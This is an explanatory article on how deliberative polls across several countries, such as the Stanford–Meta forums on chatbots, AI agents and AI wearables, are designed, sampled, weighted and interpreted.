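# Running Deliberative Polls on AI Behavior in Several Countries at Once

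## What a deliberative poll is and how it came to be used for AI behavior

A deliberative poll surveys the same sample of people twice. Between the two surveys, they read balanced information about an issue, discuss it in small moderated groups and ask experts questions. James Fishkin, the political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, first proposed the method in an August 1988 article in the *Atlantic Monthly*, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation. Governments have since used it on questions such as nuclear power and constitutional change. Since 2022, the Stanford lab has also run deliberative polls in several countries at once for technology companies. Most of those held since 2023 have dealt with how AI systems should behave, including whether a chatbot may act like a human being and what an AI agent (software that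 carries out tasks on a user's behalf) may do without asking first.

### What the method estimates

George Gallup, the pioneer of American opinion polling, wrote in 1939 that newspapers, radio and the sample survey had together created a town meeting on a national scale. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) quote him as background to their own method. But the people Gallup polled did not meet. People answer an ordinary poll alone, in a few minutes, and often on matters they have never had reason to think about. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* uses the social scientists' term "rational ignorance" for this lack of knowledge. One person's opinion hardly ever changes a policy, so few people have reason to spend time studying one.

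New AI products make the problem worse. In November 2025, the lab polled Americans on AI wearables, such as glasses with a built-in AI assistant. Before the event, 46% of participants picked the accurate description of an AI wearable from a list, and 60% did afterward (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The share who gave no opinion on whether AI glasses should decide for themselves what to record fell from 13% to 4% after deliberation.

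According to *Considered Opinions*, an article by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell on deliberative polling in Britain, an ordinary poll shows what the public thinks, however little thought lies behind it, while a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it knew more and had thought harder. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin asks what the public would want done if it could consider the issue under good conditions, or the best that organizers can manage. By good conditions he means accurate, evidence-based arguments for and against each option, a chance to discuss them at length, and answers to people's questions as they arise.

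Fishkin does not expect anyone to become an expert in a weekend. Experts can estimate what a policy will cost and whom it may harm, but which harms are worth accepting is a question of values, and experts who settle it without consulting the public will most likely rely on their own. In Fishkin's view, ordinary polls cannot easily supply the public's values, because general values turn into slogans when they are not tied to a particular choice. Most people will say that they value privacy. It is harder to decide whether AI glasses should interrupt the wearer for permission every time they find something worth capturing, because that protects privacy at the expense of convenience. The American participants in the wearables poll were split on this even after deliberating, with 46% in favor and 33% against.

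A deliberative poll estimates what a country's population would think about a subject, such as AI glasses, if everyone sat down to discuss it. Because that will never happen, nobody can check the estimate directly, and its credibility has to come from the sample and the conditions of the discussion. The poll also doesn't forecast how customers will react to a product next month, because most of them will not have deliberated, and they may dislike a design that a well-briefed sample of their compatriots endorsed.

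### From the first survey to the second

The chatbot poll of October 2023 followed the usual sequence, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers for each step. The poll began with a baseline survey, in which the polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, all from its opt-in panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. YouGov also asked them whether they would join a series of online discussions, and 5,476 were interested.

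YouGov then invited 3,974 of the interested people to the event and put the other 1,502 in a control group, whose members answer both surveys but get no briefing and join no discussion. Both groups consist of people keen enough to volunteer, and if invitations are assigned at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. If similar kinds of people then drop out of each group, a difference that emerges between them by the second survey suggests that the event caused it.

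Participants receive a text and companion videos that explain the topic and give arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee vets these briefing materials. Each proposal is a statement about how an AI system should behave, and participants usually rate it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The 2023 poll had 38 proposals. For the wearables poll, the lab added a chatbot that could answer questions only from the briefing materials. About 57% of American participants used it, as did 85% of Indian participants, according to a separate report on India (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

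Participants talk in video groups, called rooms, of usually 8 to 15 people on Stanford's online platform. An automated moderator manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have stayed silent, intervenes against incivility and moves the group from one proposal to the next. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how the automated moderator's design mirrors the lab's guidelines for human moderators, who must not express opinions, take a show of hands, correct false statements or seek consensus. The method is built on accurate information, and the vetted arguments on the screen, other people in the room and the experts are supposed to provide the corrections.

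Near the end of each discussion, the participants in each room write the questions they most want answered. A panel of experts with competing views then answers a selection of them live in a plenary session. Room discussions and plenary sessions alternate. At the end, the participants and the control group fill in the second survey, which repeats the questions of the first. Their answers are confidential, so nobody has to defend a rating in front of the room. In 2023, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group completed this survey.

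A participant's answer in that last survey is a considered opinion whether or not it has changed. Chang and colleagues stress this because a participant who keeps the same view after hearing the counterarguments has still considered it. The wearables poll in India produced both kinds of result. The average rating for letting glasses decide alone what to record fell from 5.7 to 4.4, while the average for keeping the user in control went from 7.8 to 8.0, a difference well within chance. The stable rating is less newsworthy, but it is at least as useful to a company designing glasses because it reflects a preference that participants kept after hearing the arguments against it.

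The online polls use fewer surveys and less discussion than the events that Fishkin first designed. openDemocracy's introduction to the method describes three questionnaires, given at the initial interview, on arrival and at the end of the weekend. Comparing the first with the third measures all change since the interview, including the effects of what people read and talked about at home, while comparing the second with the third isolates the effect of the weekend. The AI polls used two surveys, so they allow only the broader comparison. In-person polls also typically lasted several days. The hours that Gelauff and colleagues list for each AI poll work out to about two hours in discussion rooms per person in 2023 and 2024, and about 1.7 hours in each of the two polls of November 2025. These figures exclude plenary sessions and reading, and people who left early lower the average, but this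 is still a modest amount of the extended discussion that Fishkin's definition calls for.

### How it differs from other ways of asking the public

Gelauff and colleagues classify structured discussions by group size, whether people take part at the same time, whether they speak or write, and what result the organizers want. In a deliberative poll, people talk live in small groups, and the organizers want each person's individual opinion at the end.

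Focus groups let researchers hear people discuss a product or find out where an idea confuses them, but a dozen people are too few to estimate what share of a country holds a view. Fishkin raises the same objection to citizens' juries, even those with about 25 members. With so few people, nobody can test whether the group resembles the public or whether a change in its opinions is more than noise.

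Citizens' assemblies are the method most similar to deliberative polls. A cross-section of the public also learns about an issue and discusses it, often over weeks or months, but the members finish by agreeing on recommendations in their own words. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly of this kind, independent of AI companies and national governments. An assembly can come up with options its organizers never thought of, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can raise new ideas in discussion but rate only proposals that others have written. The poll does, however, record the full distribution of opinion, including minority views, because participants don't have to agree. Fishkin worries that people find it hard to resist going along with the group when it must reach a common verdict, so he has them answer confidential questionnaires.

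Large online consultations leave out the live discussion of a deliberative poll. People type their answers and react to statements that others have written, so a consultation can reach many people quickly and cheaply, and can cover more countries than a deliberative poll can. However, participants don't have to respond aloud to a stranger who disagrees with them, and they have no panel of experts to question. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a round of its Global Dialogues on AI agents alongside one of Stanford's polls, as it announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

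### From virtual worlds to AI agents

Gelauff and colleagues count more than 50 in-person deliberations that Fishkin's center organized between 1990 and 2017, including one on energy policy in Texas and one on constitutional change in Mongolia. Each required flights, hotels and trained moderators for a few hundred people. By 2004 Fishkin and his colleagues had also tried deliberative polling online, but the early platforms often did not bring economies of scale. Stanford's current platform, in use since 2018, removed most of those costs, which had been the main obstacle to polling many countries in the same week.

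Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became the main customer for these polls. According to its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), the company started with a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 participants in five countries. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), it then announced a far larger event, to be run by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, using Stanford's method and platform. Meta has called these polls "Community Forums" ever since. The first full one, in December 2022, was about harassment in virtual worlds, and later polls followed almost the same sequence.

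In 2022 participants rated 56 proposals about what platform owners should do to people who misbehave, or to those who let them. From October 2023 the polls were instead about how the software itself should behave. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* lists questions such as which sources a chatbot should draw on and whether users may have romantic relationships with one. A year later, participants in five other countries considered nineteen proposals on AI agents. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarizes these proposals, which included how an agent should remember a user's habits and whether it should tell users when it is detecting their emotions.

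In November 2025 the lab ran two polls in India and the United States. Six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) backed the one on AI agents, called the Industry-Wide Forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants accepted agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalizing anything. Meta alone backed the other poll, which was on wearables. The lab announced another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026 with more companies and a wider agenda, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

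| Date | Question | Countries | Languages | Analyzed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | How far should platform owners go to protect people from bullying and harassment in virtual worlds? | 32 countries | 19 or 23 (sources differ) | More than 6,300 |
| October 2023 | What principles should guide how AI chatbots engage with users? | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Portuguese, German, Spanish, English | 1,545 |
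| October 2024 | How should AI agents personalize what they do, and how should agents and users interact? | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | English, Hindi, Turkish, Arabic | 887 |
| November 2025 | How should people use AI agents, and where do they see most value in them? | India, United States | Hindi, English | 503 |
| November 2025 | How do expectations of privacy change as AI wearables spread, and who should set the rules? | India, United States | Hindi, English | 580 (261 in India, 319 in the United States) |

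Other sources give different totals for these polls. Gelauff and colleagues count everyone assigned to at least one room, which gives 1,602 people for October 2023 and 7,863 for December 2022. Published reports generally count only people who completed both surveys, but this does not explain every difference. For the 2022 poll, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®* reports more than 6,300 deliberators speaking 23 languages, while Meta reports a sample of 6,488 and Gelauff and colleagues record 19 languages. For the wearables poll, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* lists 550 participants, 30 fewer than the two full reports.

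### Seven conditions

A company might read the last of these polls and conclude that people in India and the United States want to control when AI glasses record. Most of what the company needs to check is among Fishkin's twelve requirements for a sound deliberative poll, but he wrote them for polls of a single public. With several countries, the company also needs to check whose opinion the result represents and whether answers in different languages can be compared. In all, seven things must be true for its conclusion to hold.

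1. The result belongs to a defined public. The 2022 poll spoke for the world's social media users and the later ones for the adults of particular countries, and neither group is the same as the people who use a company's products.
2. The sample resembles that public, in its opinions before the event as well as in age, gender and education. Fishkin sees little reason to listen at the end to a group that was skewed at the start.
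3. The information is balanced. Participants get the strongest evidence-based arguments on each side of a proposal, and people who disagree about the issue have checked them.
4. Discussion takes place on equal terms, so that nobody dominates a room and people who read with difficulty can still take a full part.
5. Answers are comparable and candid. A 7 in Hindi has to express about as much support as a 7 in English, and people have to feel free to write down what they think, including about their own government.
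6. Deliberation caused the change. Opinions on AI also move with the news, and some people answer differently the second time for no particular reason, which is why there is a control group.
7. The change reflects reasons. Participants who moved did so because an argument persuaded them, and would not have moved just as far to fit in with whichever room the software had put them in.

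## One international deliberation or several national ones

Organizers of a deliberative poll in several countries have to decide which participants will talk to each other. In separate national polls, people in every country consider the same proposals but discuss them only with compatriots. A poll with language rooms is a single event for many countries, but organizers group participants by language or region, so people from different countries meet only if they share one of these. In mixed rooms, people from several countries talk to each other through interpreters. The design determines whose opinion the poll measures and whether participants hear the reasoning of people from other countries before giving their own opinions.

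### Separate national polls

Chang and colleagues ask readers to treat the chatbot poll of October 2023 as "four independent deliberations". YouGov recruited the Brazilian, German, Spanish and American samples separately and weighted each to its own country's population. It aimed for 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many. Participants then talked with others from their own country, in that country's language.

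Polling each country separately allows conclusions about each one. After deliberating, 81.7% of Brazilian participants thought that AI has a positive impact, compared with 54.4% of Americans. The four polls also serve as repetitions of one experiment. The share with a positive view rose in every country, by between 4.1 and 8.8 percentage points. A rise in Spain alone might have come from a local news story or an unusual group of volunteers, but that is a less likely explanation for a rise in all four countries. However, all four samples worked through the same 38 proposals and accompanying arguments, so a slant in those arguments could have pushed all four in the same direction.

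The four polls do not represent world opinion. Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users, and none is in Africa or Asia. The results also cannot show what Germans would think after hearing why so many Brazilians are optimistic about AI, because the Germans deliberated without any Brazilians.

The lab has not always kept to this reading in its publicity. On its web page *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the lab advertises the 2023 results as "the global public's nuanced views" on chatbots. The page also summarizes the 2024 poll on AI agents. One finding, given without a breakdown by country, is that participants favored human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

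Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes the 2024 poll as "five independent deliberations" because the lab recruited the five samples independently. But the poll used four languages for five countries, and many people in India, Nigeria and South Africa speak English. If Nigerians and South Africans shared rooms, they influenced each other, so their results are not fully independent even though the lab recruited them independently. For 2023, Chang and colleagues rule this out by stating that each country deliberated separately.

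### The 2022 poll and its worldwide public

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that 14 survey firms recruited participants across nine regions of the world for Meta's 2022 poll on virtual worlds, and that the control group was of comparable size. Gelauff and colleagues record 890 discussion rooms in 19 languages. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers of 6,342 participants to study opinion mixing (how far people change rank relative to one another). Each person could join up to four room discussions, scheduled to last five hours in total, but the average participant spent about 2.4 hours in them. Dividing the total hours participants spent in rooms by the total hours the rooms ran gives an average of about 11 people in a room at a time.

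The platform's software fills rooms as people arrive. Its designers had originally expected organizers to assign everyone to a room in advance, but this proved impractical, mainly because nobody could predict how many people would turn up. The software draws people at random from those waiting for the same agenda, language and time slot until a room reaches its ideal size, then starts on the next room. It holds people back until there are enough for a room of the minimum size. Latecomers can therefore end up together in the last rooms.

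Nationality is not one of the sorting criteria. The poll covered 32 countries in 19 languages, so some languages must have been used in more than one country. Some rooms may well have been international, although Gelauff and colleagues do not record how many. Participants whose language was used in only one of the countries would have met only compatriots. Davies (2023), who reviewed the poll for Connected by Data, an organization that promotes public participation in decisions about data, was impressed by its scale but did not think that randomly formed rooms, closely managed by software, had let the participants become a community. He also found little information on how the organizers had translated or adapted the materials for each country.

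The poll's worldwide public is therefore mostly a product of weighting. The lab weighted the answers to represent the world's social media users, with China as the main exception. It describes the procedure in a separate methodology report, but the principle is common to weighted surveys. Suppose that country A has 400 million social media users, country B has 20 million, and 200 people deliberate in each. Each participant from A then represents two million users and each participant from B represents 100,000, so one person from A counts as much as 20 people from B in the global figure.

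Using its weights, the lab found that support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for removing spaces with repeated bullying reached only 43%. The 71% estimates what the world's social media users outside China would think if they deliberated in rooms like these. It could reflect 71% support in every country, or near-unanimous support in a few countries with many users and majorities against in many small ones, and a company would want to know which was the case.

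### How the weights change a pooled percentage

A pooled percentage is a weighted average. If p is the share in favor in each country, w is the country's weight and the weights add up to 1, then:

pooled share = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The 2023 results can serve as an example, although Chang and colleagues advise against reading them as one deliberation. After deliberating, 81.7% of participants in Brazil thought that AI has a positive impact, compared with 61.0% in Germany, 74.6% in Spain and 54.4% in the United States. The last row of the table uses rounded total populations of 212, 84, 48 and 340 million.

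| What counts equally | Brazil's weight | Germany's weight | Spain's weight | United States' weight | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 67.9% |
| Each participant | 21.7% | 26.0% | 26.8% | 25.4% | 67.5% |
| Each inhabitant | 31.0% | 12.3% | 7.0% | 49.7% | 65.1% |

The rows use the same answers and differ only in how they weight the countries, yet a company that required two-thirds support before acting would go ahead under the first two weightings but not the third. Other weightings can produce a much wider gap. If a product has 60% of its users in Brazil and the rest spread evenly over the other three countries, weighting by users gives 74.4%. Depending on the weights, the result can fall anywhere between the American figure and the Brazilian one, but not outside that range.

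Weighting countries by population suits a claim about people in general, while a company that wants to know about its customers needs to weight by number of users. Equal weights give every country the same influence, whatever its size. No weighting suits every purpose, so organizers would do well to choose one before they see the results and to publish the national figures alongside the pooled figure.

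### Mixed rooms in the European Union

Two deliberative polls in the European Union brought together citizens of different countries. In the first, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Tomorrow's Europe, the first EU-wide Deliberative Poll*, a random sample of 362 citizens from all 27 member states met in the European Parliament building in Brussels in October 2007. They deliberated for a weekend in 23 languages, with simultaneous interpretation. Fishkin counted 22 languages in openDemocracy's *A visit to the Europe-wide public sphere*. Only five of the small groups met in English, and the interpreters had to handle combinations such as Finnish, Portuguese and Italian.

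On some questions, participants from the newer member states moved by 20 or 25 points and finished much closer to those from the older ones. Support for further enlargement of the Union fell from 65% to 60%. Participants also turned against admitting Turkey and Ukraine, but nearly all of that change came from the newer member states. So even when everyone deliberates together, organizers have to break the results down by country or region to understand them.

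EuroPolis followed in 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections, with 348 participants who discussed climate change and immigration. The organizers assigned people to groups at random but limited the number of languages in each (Fishkin, Luskin and Siu, 2014, *Europolis and the European public sphere*). *Confronting European Diversity* (Fiket, Olsen and Trenz, 2014) reports 25 groups, each with two or three languages and several interpreters. The participants were very similar in age, class and left-right position to the 4,036 people who gave a first interview but did not attend. Men were slightly overrepresented, at 54%, and participants started out somewhat less restrictive on immigration.

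Fishkin and colleagues used EuroPolis to explore what a Europe-wide public sphere would be like, and set out six criteria for one. It should be inclusive, dialogic, informative, deliberative, undistorted by inequality and connected to actual decisions. They call a public sphere dialogic when people from across the Union weigh competing reasons together with mutual respect. Separate national polls cannot meet an international version of this criterion, however representative and well informed their samples are. Language rooms can meet it only among countries that share a language.

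Bringing participants from several countries together is expensive. The EuroPolis organizers, with funding from the European Community, paid for travel, three days in a hotel on the outskirts of Brussels and a daily allowance, and they needed interpreters in every group. Interpretation also limits how many people each participant hears. In a later EU citizens' panel with 24 languages, each small group kept the same dozen members throughout and had only three or four languages, to keep interpretation manageable. DemocracyNext's *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* points out that assemblies held in one language normally reshuffle their groups.

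Holding the whole discussion in English is a cheaper way to mix nationalities. Gelauff and colleagues list two worldwide events of this kind in May 2023, with 266 and 108 participants. But in most countries, people who are comfortable arguing in English don't represent the public as a whole.

The cost of bringing people to Brussels also kept the national samples tiny. The table compares the two EU polls with four online ones, including an August 2024 poll on antimicrobial resistance (the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them). That poll placed 1,495 people from six middle-income countries in 170 rooms, in six languages. The last column gives the margin of error for a simple random sample the size of each poll's average national sample, assuming opinion is evenly split. The real margins are wider because these are weighted samples of people who agreed to take part, and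 because the online counts include people who did not finish the second survey.

| Poll | Design | Countries | People | Average per country | Margin for one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's Europe, 2007 | Mixed rooms | 27 | 362 | 13 | ±27 points |
| EuroPolis, 2009 | Mixed rooms | 27 | 348 | 13 | ±27 points |
| Virtual worlds, 2022 | Language rooms | 32 | 7,863 | 246 | ±6 points |
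| AI chatbots, 2023 | Separate national polls | 4 | 1,602 | 400 | ±5 points |
| Antimicrobial resistance, 2024 | Rooms by language | 6 | 1,495 | 249 | ±6 points |
| AI agents, 2024 | Described as separate national polls | 5 | 911 | 182 | ±7 points |

With 13 people per country, the EU polls could measure opinion among Europeans as a whole, or in large blocs such as the newer member states, but gave almost no information about individual countries such as Portugal or Finland.

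Most EuroPolis participants thought the conversation across languages had worked. Only 12% called language a barrier, and 88% agreed that participation in their group had been equal. Fiket and colleagues checked this against recordings of the immigration discussions in four of the 25 groups. They counted each language group's contributions and adjusted for its number of speakers. On this measure, equal participation would give the moderator's language a share of about 50% in the first three groups below and about 33% in the last. Their figures treat the third group as two blocs, with British and Irish participants in one and French and Luxembourgish participants in the other.

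| Languages in the group | Moderator's language | Its share in the first discussion | While writing questions | After the plenary session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, English | Italian | 43.1% | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| English, Bulgarian | English | 67.2% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| English, French, Portuguese | English | 69.2% | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| Italian, Spanish, Swedish | Italian | 65.1% | 70.6% | 62.5% |

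In the last two groups, people who shared the moderator's language dominated throughout. The Spanish speakers' share in the final group fell from 11.6% to zero. Moderators seldom stepped in to involve a language group that had gone quiet. Four groups are too few to establish that the moderator's language was the cause, as Fiket and colleagues acknowledge, and the first two groups do not fit the pattern. But the results do show that an event can get a good overall rating for equality even when speakers of one language did most of the talking in some rooms. An organizer who tries mixed rooms again should count contributions by language during the event, in time to correct an imbalance.

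Fiket and colleagues also looked at the reasons people gave. In the first discussion, 25.9% of justified statements appealed to the interests of the speaker's country or another group, and 31.5% to the good of Europe. In the discussion after the plenary session, the figures were 12.5% and 45.8%. This change would fit the hope that hearing foreigners makes people look for reasons that foreigners can accept. However, participants made only 25 justified statements in that last discussion, so 12.5% is about three of them. The study also had no single-nation groups for comparison, because every EuroPolis group used interpreters. And although a larger share of reasons appealed to the good of Europe, participants in these four groups became less favorable to moving decisions on immigration and climate change to the EU level.

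Survey questions about the experience do little to show whether the mixing made a difference. In EuroPolis, 81% said they had learned a lot about people different from themselves. In the 2022 poll, where people met only within their own language, 75% agreed with a similar statement. Evidently, people who aren't foreign can also seem very different if they differ in age, class or opinion.

### A proposal that wins everywhere for incompatible reasons

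In the 2024 poll, participants preferred AI agents adapted to their culture or region over standardized ones. After deliberating, 70% of people in each of two countries could support such a proposal for different reasons. Supporters in the first country might expect an adapted agent to uphold the majority's religious customs, while those in the second might expect it to protect minorities whose customs a standardized agent would ignore. Each public would reject the other's reason if it heard it. Support would still be 70% in each national poll and in the pooled results under any weighting, so the company would conclude that it had a rule for everybody.

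Different reasons are harmless if both publics expect the same behavior from the agent. People regularly support the same law for different reasons, and nobody thinks this makes the law invalid. But here the two publics expect different behavior. Eventually, a user from a minority will ask the agent for advice that goes against the majority's customs. The company will then have to disappoint one of the two publics, and neither 70% result will help it decide which.

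If the company can configure the agent separately for each country, each public can get the behavior it wants, and separate national polls are the right design. They work poorly when one country's choice affects the others. Antimicrobial resistance is the clearest example among these polls, because overuse of antibiotics in one country breeds resistant bacteria that spread to others. People in each of the six countries had good reason to hear what the others were willing to give up. But the poll used six languages, one for each country, and the platform groups participants into rooms by language, so most participants probably heard only people from their own country.

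Agreement between countries does not rule the problem out. The Behavioural Insights Team reported that its pilot assemblies on misleading climate content "aligned on the top policy options" across countries, languages and sessions. The team took this as a sign that such assemblies can shortlist options for a company. It did not compare participants' reasons for their choices, and a company needs to know those reasons before it can apply one option in all five countries.

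Mixed groups expose the disagreement most directly, because participants can ask someone from another country what she expects the rule to do. But with a dozen people per country, the organizers could not tell how many people in her country share her reasoning. It is probably best to combine the designs. Organizers could first run national polls and collect the main reasons from the transcripts. They could then present each country's reasons to a smaller mixed group, and to some of the original participants at home, before a final survey.

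Davies helped write a similar proposal with the organization Iswe for OpenAI's 2023 call for ideas on democratic input to AI. More than 30 local assemblies would have discussed common questions and their own priorities, followed by a synthesis assembly. The proposal was not in the final selection from about 800 applications. In the example of the adapted agent, the last survey would show whether support falls among people who have just read the other country's reasons. If it drops from 70% to 45%, the original agreement depended on their not knowing what the other public wanted.

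## Who the random sample stands for

A national figure is useful only if the people who deliberated resemble the country's public. Organizers call their samples random, but the word can refer to three steps. In random selection, organizers draw names by lot from the whole population, so everyone has some chance of being invited. In random assignment, they then split the volunteers between the event and the control group, which makes the two groups similar to each other but not necessarily to the rest of the country. In random placement, they assign participants to discussion rooms, which does not affect who attends.

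Citizens' assemblies usually begin with random selection. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), organizers invite roughly 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people, then hold a lottery among those who accept. The AI polls use random assignment and random placement, but for the chatbot poll of October 2023 YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels. A Brazilian who had never signed up with YouGov could not be invited, though a lottery drawn from a population register would have given her a small chance. Chang and colleagues don't describe how YouGov divided the volunteers between the event and the control group, so readers can't confirm that the assignment was random.

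### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

Chang and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage in 2023.

| Stage | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested in taking part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
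| Analyzed | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among those invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |

Their text gives 3,897 interviews for Spain, but the table gives 3,987. The table's figure must be right, because only 3,987 brings the total to 16,344 and produces the 10.4% participation rate that the text reports for Spain.

Chang and colleagues report that 9.4% of the people interviewed across the four countries took part. This rate understates how willing people were, because volunteers in the control group were never invited. About a third of the people interviewed were interested, and 38.9% of those invited attended and finished. If YouGov had invited every volunteer, about 13% of the people it interviewed would probably have taken part. That figure still excludes people who never joined the panel and panel members who ignored the interview request.

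Brazilians were the most likely to express interest, at 38%, but the least likely to attend. The obstacle was more likely the event itself, held by video over a weekend, than survey fatigue. In the control group, whose members only had to fill in a second questionnaire, 76.7% of Brazilians completed it, compared with 61.2% of Americans.

Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that online deliberation excludes some people, though carers and people who cannot easily travel may find it easier to attend from home. Participants need a suitable device, a good connection and enough confidence with technology to use the platform, and some have no quiet space in or near their home. The platform runs in a web browser without installation, and Gelauff and colleagues suggest training and stipends that people could spend on faster internet, childcare, equipment or a rented room. These measures do not help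 people who were left out of recruitment because they were never on an online panel.

Dropout can distort a sample that was balanced when organizers chose it. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that illness, a last-minute shift change or a childcare problem can keep anyone away, but people with fewer resources may find these problems harder to overcome. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) describes a panel sample of 2,006 people in Singapore that broadly matched the population on gender, ethnicity, housing, age, education and income. The 510 who went on to deliberate matched it less well, even though the researchers paid them 50 Singapore dollars each.

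Some people also leave after the event has started, which is the main reason Gelauff and colleagues count more participants than the published reports do. The difference was 57 people in 2023 and 24 in the 2024 poll on AI agents. In November 2025 it was 32 for the Industry-Wide Forum and 20 for the wearables poll. The platform may also count someone twice, because it identifies people by username, and a participant who switches devices or mistypes an email address can end up with two usernames. These differences are small compared with the 2,429 people who were invited in 2023 but do not appear in the results.

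### How raking works

YouGov weighted the 2023 samples by raking, a method that adjusts how much each person counts until the sample matches known facts about the population. In each country it used targets for every combination of age and gender (such as women aged 25 to 34) and a separate target for education. It weighted participants and the control group separately.

Suppose 100 people deliberate in a country where half of adults are under 45 and 30% have a degree. If 60 of the participants are under 45 and 60 have a degree, the sample is younger and more educated than the adult population.

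| Group | People in the sample | After adjusting for age | After adjusting for education | After repeating both steps | Final weight of each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, no degree | 20 | 16.7 | 28.0 | 31.4 | 1.57 |
| Under 45, degree | 40 | 33.3 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 0.46 |
| 45 or over, no degree | 20 | 25.0 | 42.0 | 38.6 | 1.93 |
| 45 or over, degree | 20 | 25.0 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 0.57 |

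To correct for age, the organizers multiply the younger groups by 50/60 and the older groups by 50/40. Each age group now counts for 50, but graduates still count for 58.3 instead of 30. The organizers then multiply the graduates by 30/58.3 and everyone else by 70/41.7. This corrects education but unbalances the ages again, since people under 45 now count for only 45.1. The organizers repeat the two steps, making smaller corrections each time, until the sample matches both targets. By then, one older person without a degree counts about as much as four young graduates.

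Raking assumes that, within each group, the people who took part think like those who didn't. Suppose that in each of the four groups, 60% of participants are enthusiastic about AI, compared with 30% of the population. Everyone in a group has the same weight, enthusiastic or not, so the weighted sample still contains 60% enthusiasts. If 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of other people support a proposal, the poll will report 64% support when the true figure is 52%. In general:

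error = (trait's share of the sample − its share of the population) × (support among people with the trait − support among people without it)

Here the error is 30% of 40 points, or 12 points. A larger sample would not reduce it, and the usual margin of error does not include it.

Interest in AI is an obvious candidate for such a trait. About 60% of participants in 2023 had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Chang and colleagues found that support for humanlike chatbots was about 20 points higher among American users than among nonusers, and support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher. If only 30% of American adults had used a chatbot by then, the baseline results on these proposals would be about 6 to 9 points too high. The gaps generally shrank a little during deliberation,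 so the error would too. It would not overturn a large majority, but it could easily decide whether a proposal passes 50%.

Organizers could correct for chatbot use by adding it to the raking targets if a good random survey had measured it in each country. Curiosity about AI and distrust of it may both affect who attends, but they would be harder to measure. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 members of an Ipsos panel in Germany about their interest in deliberation facilitated by humans or by AI. They describe an "AI penalty" and a new divide over deliberation. If people who distrust AI avoid discussions run by software, both the subject of a poll about AI and its automated moderator would discourage them from attending.

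### Testing the samples against their countries

Chang and colleagues state that the 2023 results are "generalizable to the general population of the four countries" because they are weighted. Weighting alone cannot justify this claim, and some of the demographic data are evidence against it.

The German data on education cover only secondary school. About 65% of participants had the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate that gives access to university, but the lab had no record of who had then earned a degree and who had trained for a trade. For education, raking could therefore adjust at most the share of people with the Abitur. If university graduates were more likely to volunteer than other people with the Abitur, the data would not show it.

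Brazilian participants were 38.7 years old on average, compared with 51.6 in Germany. Brazil has a younger population, but only 19.0% of its participants were over 54, compared with more than a quarter of Brazilian adults. The share is still only 19.2% in the lab's comparison with the control group, which apparently uses weighted data. YouGov's target may have described only Brazilians who are online, in which case raking would have matched the sample to a population younger than Brazilian adults as a whole.

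The Brazilian data also show how heavily weighting can rely on a few people. The report has two breakdowns of participants by education, which seem to be from before and after weighting. People with primary education or less make up 7.7% of the first and 21.7% of the second, so 26 people represented more than a fifth of the country, and each counted nearly three times. Spain had only about four participants with so little schooling, so one person's answer would change the group's figure by about 25 points. The lab nevertheless reports that this group was 30 to 40 points less supportive than other Spaniards of chatbots that put predictable answers before edgy ones.

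The sponsor and the lab disagree about who took part in the 2024 poll. CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, calls the samples representative of the general population in five countries. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the poll "solicited feedback from Meta’s users". A sample can include both Meta's users and the wider population, but it needs different weights to represent each group.

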